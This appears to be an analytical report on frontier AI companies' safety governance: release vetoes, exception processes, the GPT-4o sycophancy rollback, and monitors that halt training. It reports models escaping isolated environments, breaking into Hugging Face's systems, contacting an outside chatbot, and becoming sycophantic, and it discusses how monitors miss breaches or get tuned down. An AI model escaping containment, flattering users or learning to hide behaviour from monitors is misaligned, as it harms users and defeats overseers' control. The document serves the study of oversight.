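At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive share the decision. Google DeepMind has been vaguer about who decides. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a capability threshold could go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" found its safety case adequate. An outsider could not tell which body would review a given model, or who could overrule it.

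| Decision | Who advises or objects | Who decides | Who stands above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at OpenAI (April 2025 framework) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board, which may reverse the decision |
| Frontier training run at OpenAI (September 2026 guidelines) | A colleague who writes a dissent report | Senior reviewers, each with a veto | The board's safety committee, which can see the safety case |
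| Risk Report at Anthropic (version 3.0) | Staff who check the draft | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, which usually learn of the decision afterwards |
| General release at Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) | Not specified | The "appropriate corporate governance body" | Not specified |

### How twelve companies compare

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

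The median score for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This 55-point gap was the largest of the four areas examined. In risk analysis, the best practices together would have scored only 39%, perhaps because the science is still immature. That explanation doesn't apply to governance, since other industries worked out long ago how to give someone the authority to object.

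Few companies had written such a role into their frameworks. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

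These scores measure what companies promise in public, so a company with a strong but unwritten veto would score badly. They also measure whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. OpenAI is unusually clear about who has the final say, but this mostly shows that its advisers can be overruled.

### When one objection is enough

OpenAI's guidelines for training runs work differently, because any one of the senior reviewers can stop a run. Suppose there are three reviewers, and each would object to 60% of unsafe runs and 5% of safe ones. If they judge independently and one objection is enough, they stop

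1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

of the unsafe runs and about 14% of the safe ones. If it takes two objections, they stop 65% of the unsafe runs and fewer than 1% of the safe ones. Individual vetoes therefore suit decisions in which a false pass would be much worse than a delay.

Reviewers who read the same documents, work for the same company and face the same deadline are not independent. If the three reviewers always agreed, they would stop only 60% of the unsafe runs, the same as one reviewer. The dissent report may help by giving them an argument that didn't come from the training team. According to 卜, auditors must also get enough access to check whether the claims in the safety case are true.

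A veto is also useful only if people are willing to use it and have staff to supply the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that their dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. They say their conduct had been normal at the company until then, and ask for well-defined procedures so that staff know what is allowed. This is one side of an employment dispute, but even if OpenAI had good reasons to fire them, employees who don't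 know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safer not to object.

### GPT-4o and the testers' warning

In the clearest public case of an AI company overruling a warning, no formal gate had failed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

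Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the few users who had tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no release test for it. It gave more weight to the evaluations and the users' response than to the testers' impression, and launched the update.

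The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

No release gate applied to the testers' warning. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

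The favourable numbers were also not fully independent of the model's training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the trial, the company used the same kind of ratings, among other measures. A model trained partly to win users' approval was likely to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers were good for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in how it used the feedback.

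A vague warning can still deserve a lot of weight. Suppose that one in 20 updates with good scores has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. When they do feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is

(0.05 × 0.5)/(0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 21%.

That may not be enough to cancel an update, but it would justify waiting a few days. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to launch or withhold the update, but it could also have asked the testers for examples of what bothered them and turned those into a test. The delay would have done little harm, since the company had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

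Afterwards, OpenAI widened the list of concerns that can block a launch to include hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. Someone must now explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

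This is a real change because testers can now point to a written promise. The promise is hard to enforce, though, because OpenAI did not specify how many testers have to object or how strongly. A launch team that likes the test results can still dismiss an objection as too vague.

### Going round the gate

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorization, bypassing the company's review process for such edits. Without a review, nobody had to defend a decision to release the change.

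The company promised measures to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. It also set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing the instructions so that outsiders could see changes. This change had gone live at three in the morning. Preventing unreviewed changes addresses the cause, because a review process that employees can skip depends on all of them choosing to follow it.

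A different kind of bypass in late 2022 involved Microsoft, which had set up a safety board with OpenAI to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then acknowledged a small test of an early version without the board's prior review. The board could not enforce its decisions because Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine.

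Sometimes a release skips a gate because the rules don't require it to pass through one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability or make the existing safety reports out of date. An update that changes a model's personality without making it more capable may meet neither condition. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

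### Too little time to fail

Shortened testing is harder to prove than a bypass, because the company did run the tests. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

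In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newer models had only days to test them, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities did not come to light until two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Automation can make up for some of the lost time. A computer can run thousands of prepared questions overnight, but people need time to invent attacks that nobody has prepared. If a fault takes testers an average of *T* weeks to find, and they are equally likely to find it in any week, the chance that they miss it in *t* weeks is

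*e*^(−*t*/*T*).

If a fault takes four weeks of testing to find on average, one week of testing misses it 78% of the time, while six months misses it less than 1% of the time. Testers who missed it would report that they had found nothing, regardless of how long they had tested.

More recent complaints are about the pace of work in general. David Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's launch reports, wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International reports that he wants them to adopt the rigour of nuclear plants.

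A gate can guard against this by requiring a minimum amount of testing to pass. For instance, a company could require 200 hours of expert attacks on a new filter and treat anything less as no result. If the launch date doesn't leave room for 200 hours, someone has to request an exception, which puts the lack of time on record. Testers could still spend the hours badly, so the company should also report what they tried.

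### What a sound exception looks like

Microsoft has long had a formal process for exceptions in ordinary software. Under its Security Development Lifecycle, introduced in 2004, a product goes through a final security review before release. A security adviser from outside the product team examines the evidence, and there are three possible results.

- The product passes, because the team has fixed or mitigated every problem the review found.
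- The product passes with exceptions. The adviser and the team agree that some problems can wait, and the team logs them and corrects them in the next release.
- The adviser and the team can't agree. The adviser then can't approve the product, and the team must either meet the requirements or take the matter to senior executives.

The product team can't grant itself an exception, and an executive who wants to overrule the adviser has to do so openly. Microsoft also told teams to decide at the start of a project how serious a security bug must be to stop the release, and never to relax that standard later.

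An AI company could use the same process, though its exceptions need tighter limits. Suppose a chatbot's misuse filter passes in English but fails in Portuguese, and the team wants to launch on Monday. A sound exception might allow an English-only launch for 30 days while a named engineer repairs the filter. The head of another division would sign it and explain in writing why the model is safe to release in English. After 30 days, the software would withdraw the model unless it had passed the test or someone had signed a new exception.

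OpenAI's two frameworks already contain some of these elements.

| Part of an exception | What it prevents | Closest rule in OpenAI's frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| A named approver outside the product team | A team excusing its own failure | The chief executive or a designated person decides, and the board may reverse the decision |
| Written reasons | Excuses that nobody can check later | OpenAI publishes its reasons for major releases and documents why the risk is acceptable |
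| An expiry date | A temporary exception becoming permanent | The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it may stop holding |
| A repair plan | A known fault that nobody owns | A plan is required if OpenAI finds it has not followed the EU's code of practice |
| A published count | Exceptions becoming routine unnoticed | None |

The rule on foreseeable conditions is good, and in some ways better than a date. If a company accepts a risk because a model can't use a certain tool, for example, the justification should lapse as soon as someone connects the tool. But this works only if somebody notices the change. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the safety report it prepares under EU rules, and six months is a long time for a fault that the company knew about at launch.

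The chief executive is also an awkward choice of approver, because the person with the most authority over the product teams is also the most responsible for the company's revenue. A company could have the board's safety committee sign exceptions for the most serious failures. Board members would then share the blame if something went wrong. They may not want that, but it might make them read the evidence carefully.

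An expiry date on an exception works only if the company can withdraw the model. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so an exception for them is permanent. An expiry date also doesn't help if the failed test concerned a catastrophe that one user could cause within the 30 days. For failures like these, it makes more sense to allow no exceptions and require the model to pass a new test.

### How easy should an exception be?

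One objection to an exception process is that it gives people an approved way to ignore the gate. Suppose that 100 builds, 20 of them unsafe, go through the hypothetical safety test with 100 cases and a pass mark of 95. On average, about 23 builds fail, of which 16 are unsafe and 7 are sound, and about 4 unsafe builds pass. If an approver then grants exceptions to half of the failed builds at random, about 8 more unsafe builds get through, which triples the total to about 12.

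Even a good approver releases some unsafe builds. One who approves 80% of the sound builds that the gate blocked and only 20% of the unsafe ones releases about 5 more sound builds but also about 3 more unsafe ones, which nearly doubles the number of unsafe releases. The approver should therefore ask for more testing before relying on judgement. With 500 test cases instead of 100, nearly all of the sound builds would pass the gate and need no exception.

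Supporters of an exception process reply that people go round a gate that has no legitimate way through. A team whose build has failed can repair it, ask for an exception or bypass the gate. If the team considers only its own time, the expected costs are

*D* for a repair, *E* + (1 − *a*)*D* for an exception, and *cF* for a bypass,

where *D* is the delay, *E* is the work of applying, *a* is the chance of approval, *c* is the chance that someone discovers the bypass and *F* is the cost of being caught.

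Suppose a repair takes ten days, applying for an exception takes one day, and the approver grants half of all requests. The expected delay from applying is then six days, including the repair if the request is denied. If the team bypasses the gate instead, with a 10% chance of being caught and losing the equivalent of 30 days, its expected loss is only three days. The team therefore has a reason to bypass the gate, although most people would hesitate to break a rule just to save three days.

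Making a bypass easier to detect is a better way to encourage asking than approving 90% of requests, which would reduce the expected loss from asking to two days but leave an approver who stops very little. If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, a bypass loses the team an expected 15 days, and the team will ask even though the approver refuses half of all requests. A company that wants a strict approver therefore first needs software that blocks unapproved releases or at least reports them. xAI's plan to prevent edits without review and the signed manifest in Eslamimehr's design both do this.

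The published count of exceptions can also mislead if managers treat a low number as the goal. Teams may stop asking for exceptions, or approvers may relabel them as passes. A company that reports no exceptions for a year may have had no failed builds, but its pass mark may also be too low, or its teams may be avoiding the gate. It would be easier to tell these cases apart if the company also published how many builds failed and how many bypasses were discovered later.

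## Monitors that halt training automatically

A release gate can't prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, before anyone had approved a release, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI responded by adding gates to the training process, so that certain alarms from a monitor stop the job. This could avoid some of the problems of release gates, because staff don't have to confront a launch team if the software has already stopped the work.

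### Two pauses in three months

Right after the attack, OpenAI paused research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what else could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. In August, OpenAI slowed other work too because of signs that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber risks.

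The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report links the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment.

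The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that an agent working on a search exercise sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot reports that the kill switch failed, so the delay may have been due more to faulty equipment than to reluctance to use the switch.

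Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, the company investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers of its systems.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI mainly monitors the part of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools, because that is when the model can affect other systems. These attempts are a form of inference, which means running a model to produce output.

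Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, simple detectors read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. The investigators examine what the model did with its tools, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have a separate 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

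Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the same two limits. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) goes further, reporting that the flagged process is "immediately halted" if the teams can't clear the alarm in time. OpenAI's wording is weaker because it leaves the pausing to people. A job could also run for an hour after the first sign of trouble even if the teams met both limits. Still, the word "conclusively" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

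The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After its warning about Astra on 7 August, OpenAI extended it to everything Astra did with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers, an amount much smaller than 20% of the company's total computing. Adding 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of work makes monitoring a sixth of the total, not the fifth of a computing cluster that eWeek describes. Even so, if a run had a fixed number of chips and inference limited its speed, ten weeks of training would take twelve, a delay as long as the whole August pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI won't bill customers for monitoring, so the company has a continuing reason to look for savings.

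### Why a good monitor gives mostly false alarms

Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor checks 100,000 sessions a day and that ten of them contain a real breach. The monitor catches 99% of breaches and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless sessions. The chance that any given alarm is real is

*bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*) ≈ 1%,

where *b* is the share of sessions with a breach, *d* is the share of breaches that the monitor catches and *f* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The detector is accurate, but there are so many harmless sessions that 1% of them far outnumber the breaches. For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

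A second check helps a great deal. Suppose an automated investigator reviews each flagged session, confirms 95% of the real breaches and dismisses 99% of the false alarms.

| Invented example, per day | Sessions | Flagged by the monitor | Still flagged after the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breaches | 10 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Harmless sessions | 99,990 | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | | about 1% | about 48% |

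If people spent half an hour on every alarm from the monitor alone, they would need about 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. With the second check, reviewing the remaining alarms takes about ten hours a day, but the system misses about 18 breaches a month instead of 3. The example also assumes that the investigator's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If both rely on the model's written reasoning and that reasoning omits the model's intentions, the second check won't catch a breach that the first one missed.

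Checking at every token makes false alarms harder to avoid. A detector with a 1 in 10 million chance of a false alarm at each token would still flag nearly 10% of harmless million-token sessions if the tokens were independent. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a company has to measure false alarms per session to know how many its staff will have to handle.

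Staff who see 99 false alarms for every real one will learn to dismiss them, as Google's engineers did with unreliable tests. Training the model to stop triggering the monitor is not a safe solution either, because it can teach the model to hide the behaviour.

### Stop first or check first?

When an alarm goes off, the default can be either to keep the job running while staff investigate or to halt it at once and have staff restart it if the alarm was false. OpenAI's August rule lets the job continue during the check, but the job is supposed to pause if the check is inconclusive.

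Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the damage a real breach would do during the check, and *C* the cost of halting the job for that time. Stopping first is better if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips at $3 an hour each, so halting it for half an hour to check an alarm costs $75,000. If 48% of alarms are real, halting before checking saves money on average as long as a breach would do more than about $80,000 of damage in that half hour. If only 1% are real, the damage has to exceed about $7.6 million. A company that reduces false alarms can therefore justify halting automatically for much smaller dangers.

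As with a launch, the company may not count all of the damage. If it bears only a tenth of the damage, the $80,000 becomes $800,000 for the company, and it will prefer to keep the job running in cases where everyone else would want the job to stop.

The cost also depends on how much the alarm stops. Halting one session out of thousands costs almost nothing. But if the session escaped through a weakness in the training environment, other sessions could use the same weakness, so the company has to halt the whole run or even every run. At $150,000 an hour, pausing one run of this size for 11 days would cost about $40 million. Nearly all of that would come from the time spent on the repair, and staff who expect such a repair may hesitate to confirm the alarm.

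### Stopping within 35 seconds

By November, OpenAI had made one type of alarm halt training automatically. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, so any contact with it means that something has failed. This alarm is well suited to an automatic halt because it requires much less interpretation than a judgement that the model seems deceptive, and there should be few innocent explanations.

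OpenAI also built a central stop system, described in its *Control Room*. The system covers all the inference that OpenAI's researchers run, including the attempts that models make during training. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. It does this in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay occurs because the infrastructure stores each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

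That is a huge improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only after the decision to halt. If the September event happened again and the monitor took another 15 minutes to raise the alarm, even an automatic halt would come after that delay. OpenAI has run as many as 10,000 agents together on one research problem. That many agents would work a combined 2,500 hours in the 15 minutes before the alarm and another 97 hours in the 35 seconds after it, so faster detection would now help much more than a faster halt.

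If Control Room itself breaks down, output from frontier research jobs stops too, which engineers call failing closed. This prevents a fault in the safety system from leaving models running without a way to stop them, but every fault also interrupts research. If the system worked 99.9% of the time, its faults would stop frontier research for about 43 minutes a month. That would give researchers a reason to want a more reliable system, or an exemption from it.

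### Reviews as a model leaves the laboratory

OpenAI's safety reviews distinguish three stages, and the company relies on different protections at each. The Japanese account summarizes the arrangement OpenAI published on 18 November.

| Stage | What is new about the risk | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The model may not have finished its safety training, and takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually | Isolation and monitoring |
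| Staff use | The model can reach the internet, internal Slack messages, source code and company systems | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Many more users and tasks, and some users who want to cause harm | Good behaviour, filters and investigations of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone during research, so it tries to make escape difficult and has its strongest models attack the barriers repeatedly. Staff use removes much of that isolation, so OpenAI first tests for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how the new model would behave. During staff use, it continues to monitor all of a frontier model's output, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

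Unlike Control Room, the reviews require people to weigh the results. In late September, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised security concerns. Beaumont quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour.

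This is a good example of human judgement stopping a release, but the timing was unusual. OpenAI had already paused its most advanced training, and its president was due at a White House event on AI the next day, so caution was easier to defend than usual. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was also the next day and would have been a natural place to present a new model.

### Anthropic's holds by the calendar

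Constantin reports that in August Anthropic saw no need to slow down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced that Anthropic would pause general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

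*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic delayed training because it wanted better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. No alarm triggered the delay, and there had been no incident or credible suspicion of one. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

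A hold based on time has no false alarms, and staff can't avoid it by testing a model badly. Outsiders could also check it fairly easily if they could see when training began and ended. But the six weeks will end whether or not the security work has succeeded. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary. Someone therefore still has to judge in January whether the work is good enough. The pause in releases depends on a similar judgement about the filters.

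The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic delays one training run while its other research continues, so the company can improve its methods in the meantime and then train a better model in January.

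Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may matter that much to Anthropic's position in the race even if the forecast is right, since a rival could reach the dangerous capabilities first, at almost the same date. But if continued research makes up most of the lost time, the delay also sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

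The delay is also meant to allow time for work on protection against theft, which has to be in place before a dangerous model exists. Six weeks of that work could be valuable even if the model arrives only slightly later than it would have. The forecast doesn't measure this benefit, but Anthropic could provide some evidence of it by publishing what it fixed before pretraining started.

The 14-day wait may slow progress more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout a period in which AI rapidly took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence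 by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable. Lifland, like Häggström, would prefer a pause, but sees some value in practising the technique on a small scale.

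Even this simple rule needs interpretation, because someone at Anthropic has to decide whether a new model advances the frontier, when its training has finished, and whether a project counts as capabilities research. Work on making a model follow instructions, for instance, can make it safer and more useful for research, so a team that wanted the new model early could describe its project as safety work.

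### Who chooses the trigger and the restart

Automation helps most when an alarm goes off. An engineer who halts an expensive run by hand may have to explain a false alarm to angry colleagues. If software halts the run under a rule that everyone accepted months earlier, the engineer doesn't need the courage to stop it, and the people who want to continue have to justify doing so.

An automatic halt can't respond to something that nobody chose to monitor. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, because it had underestimated the model. A faster shutdown wouldn't have helped until somebody noticed the problem. If halts become annoying, a team can also raise the monitor's alarm threshold, which reduces the number of halts without leaving any override on record. To detect this, a company could regularly plant harmless imitations of a breach and publish how many the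 monitor catches, along with the number of alarms, halts and restarts.

The decision to restart is harder to automate. Software can confirm that a network connection is closed, but not that a model that looked for one is safe to train further. In September, OpenAI made restarting conditional on its own confidence in additional safeguards, and decided for itself when it had met that condition. The company's safety case guidelines, published during that pause, give reviewers outside the training team a veto over continuing a run. This is a better restart rule than leaving the decision to the people losing $150,000 an hour, although the reviewers still work for OpenAI.

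Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as public releases, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, since companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But Lifland sees no way to avoid disputed judgement calls about when to use it, given how little anyone yet knows about measuring these risks.
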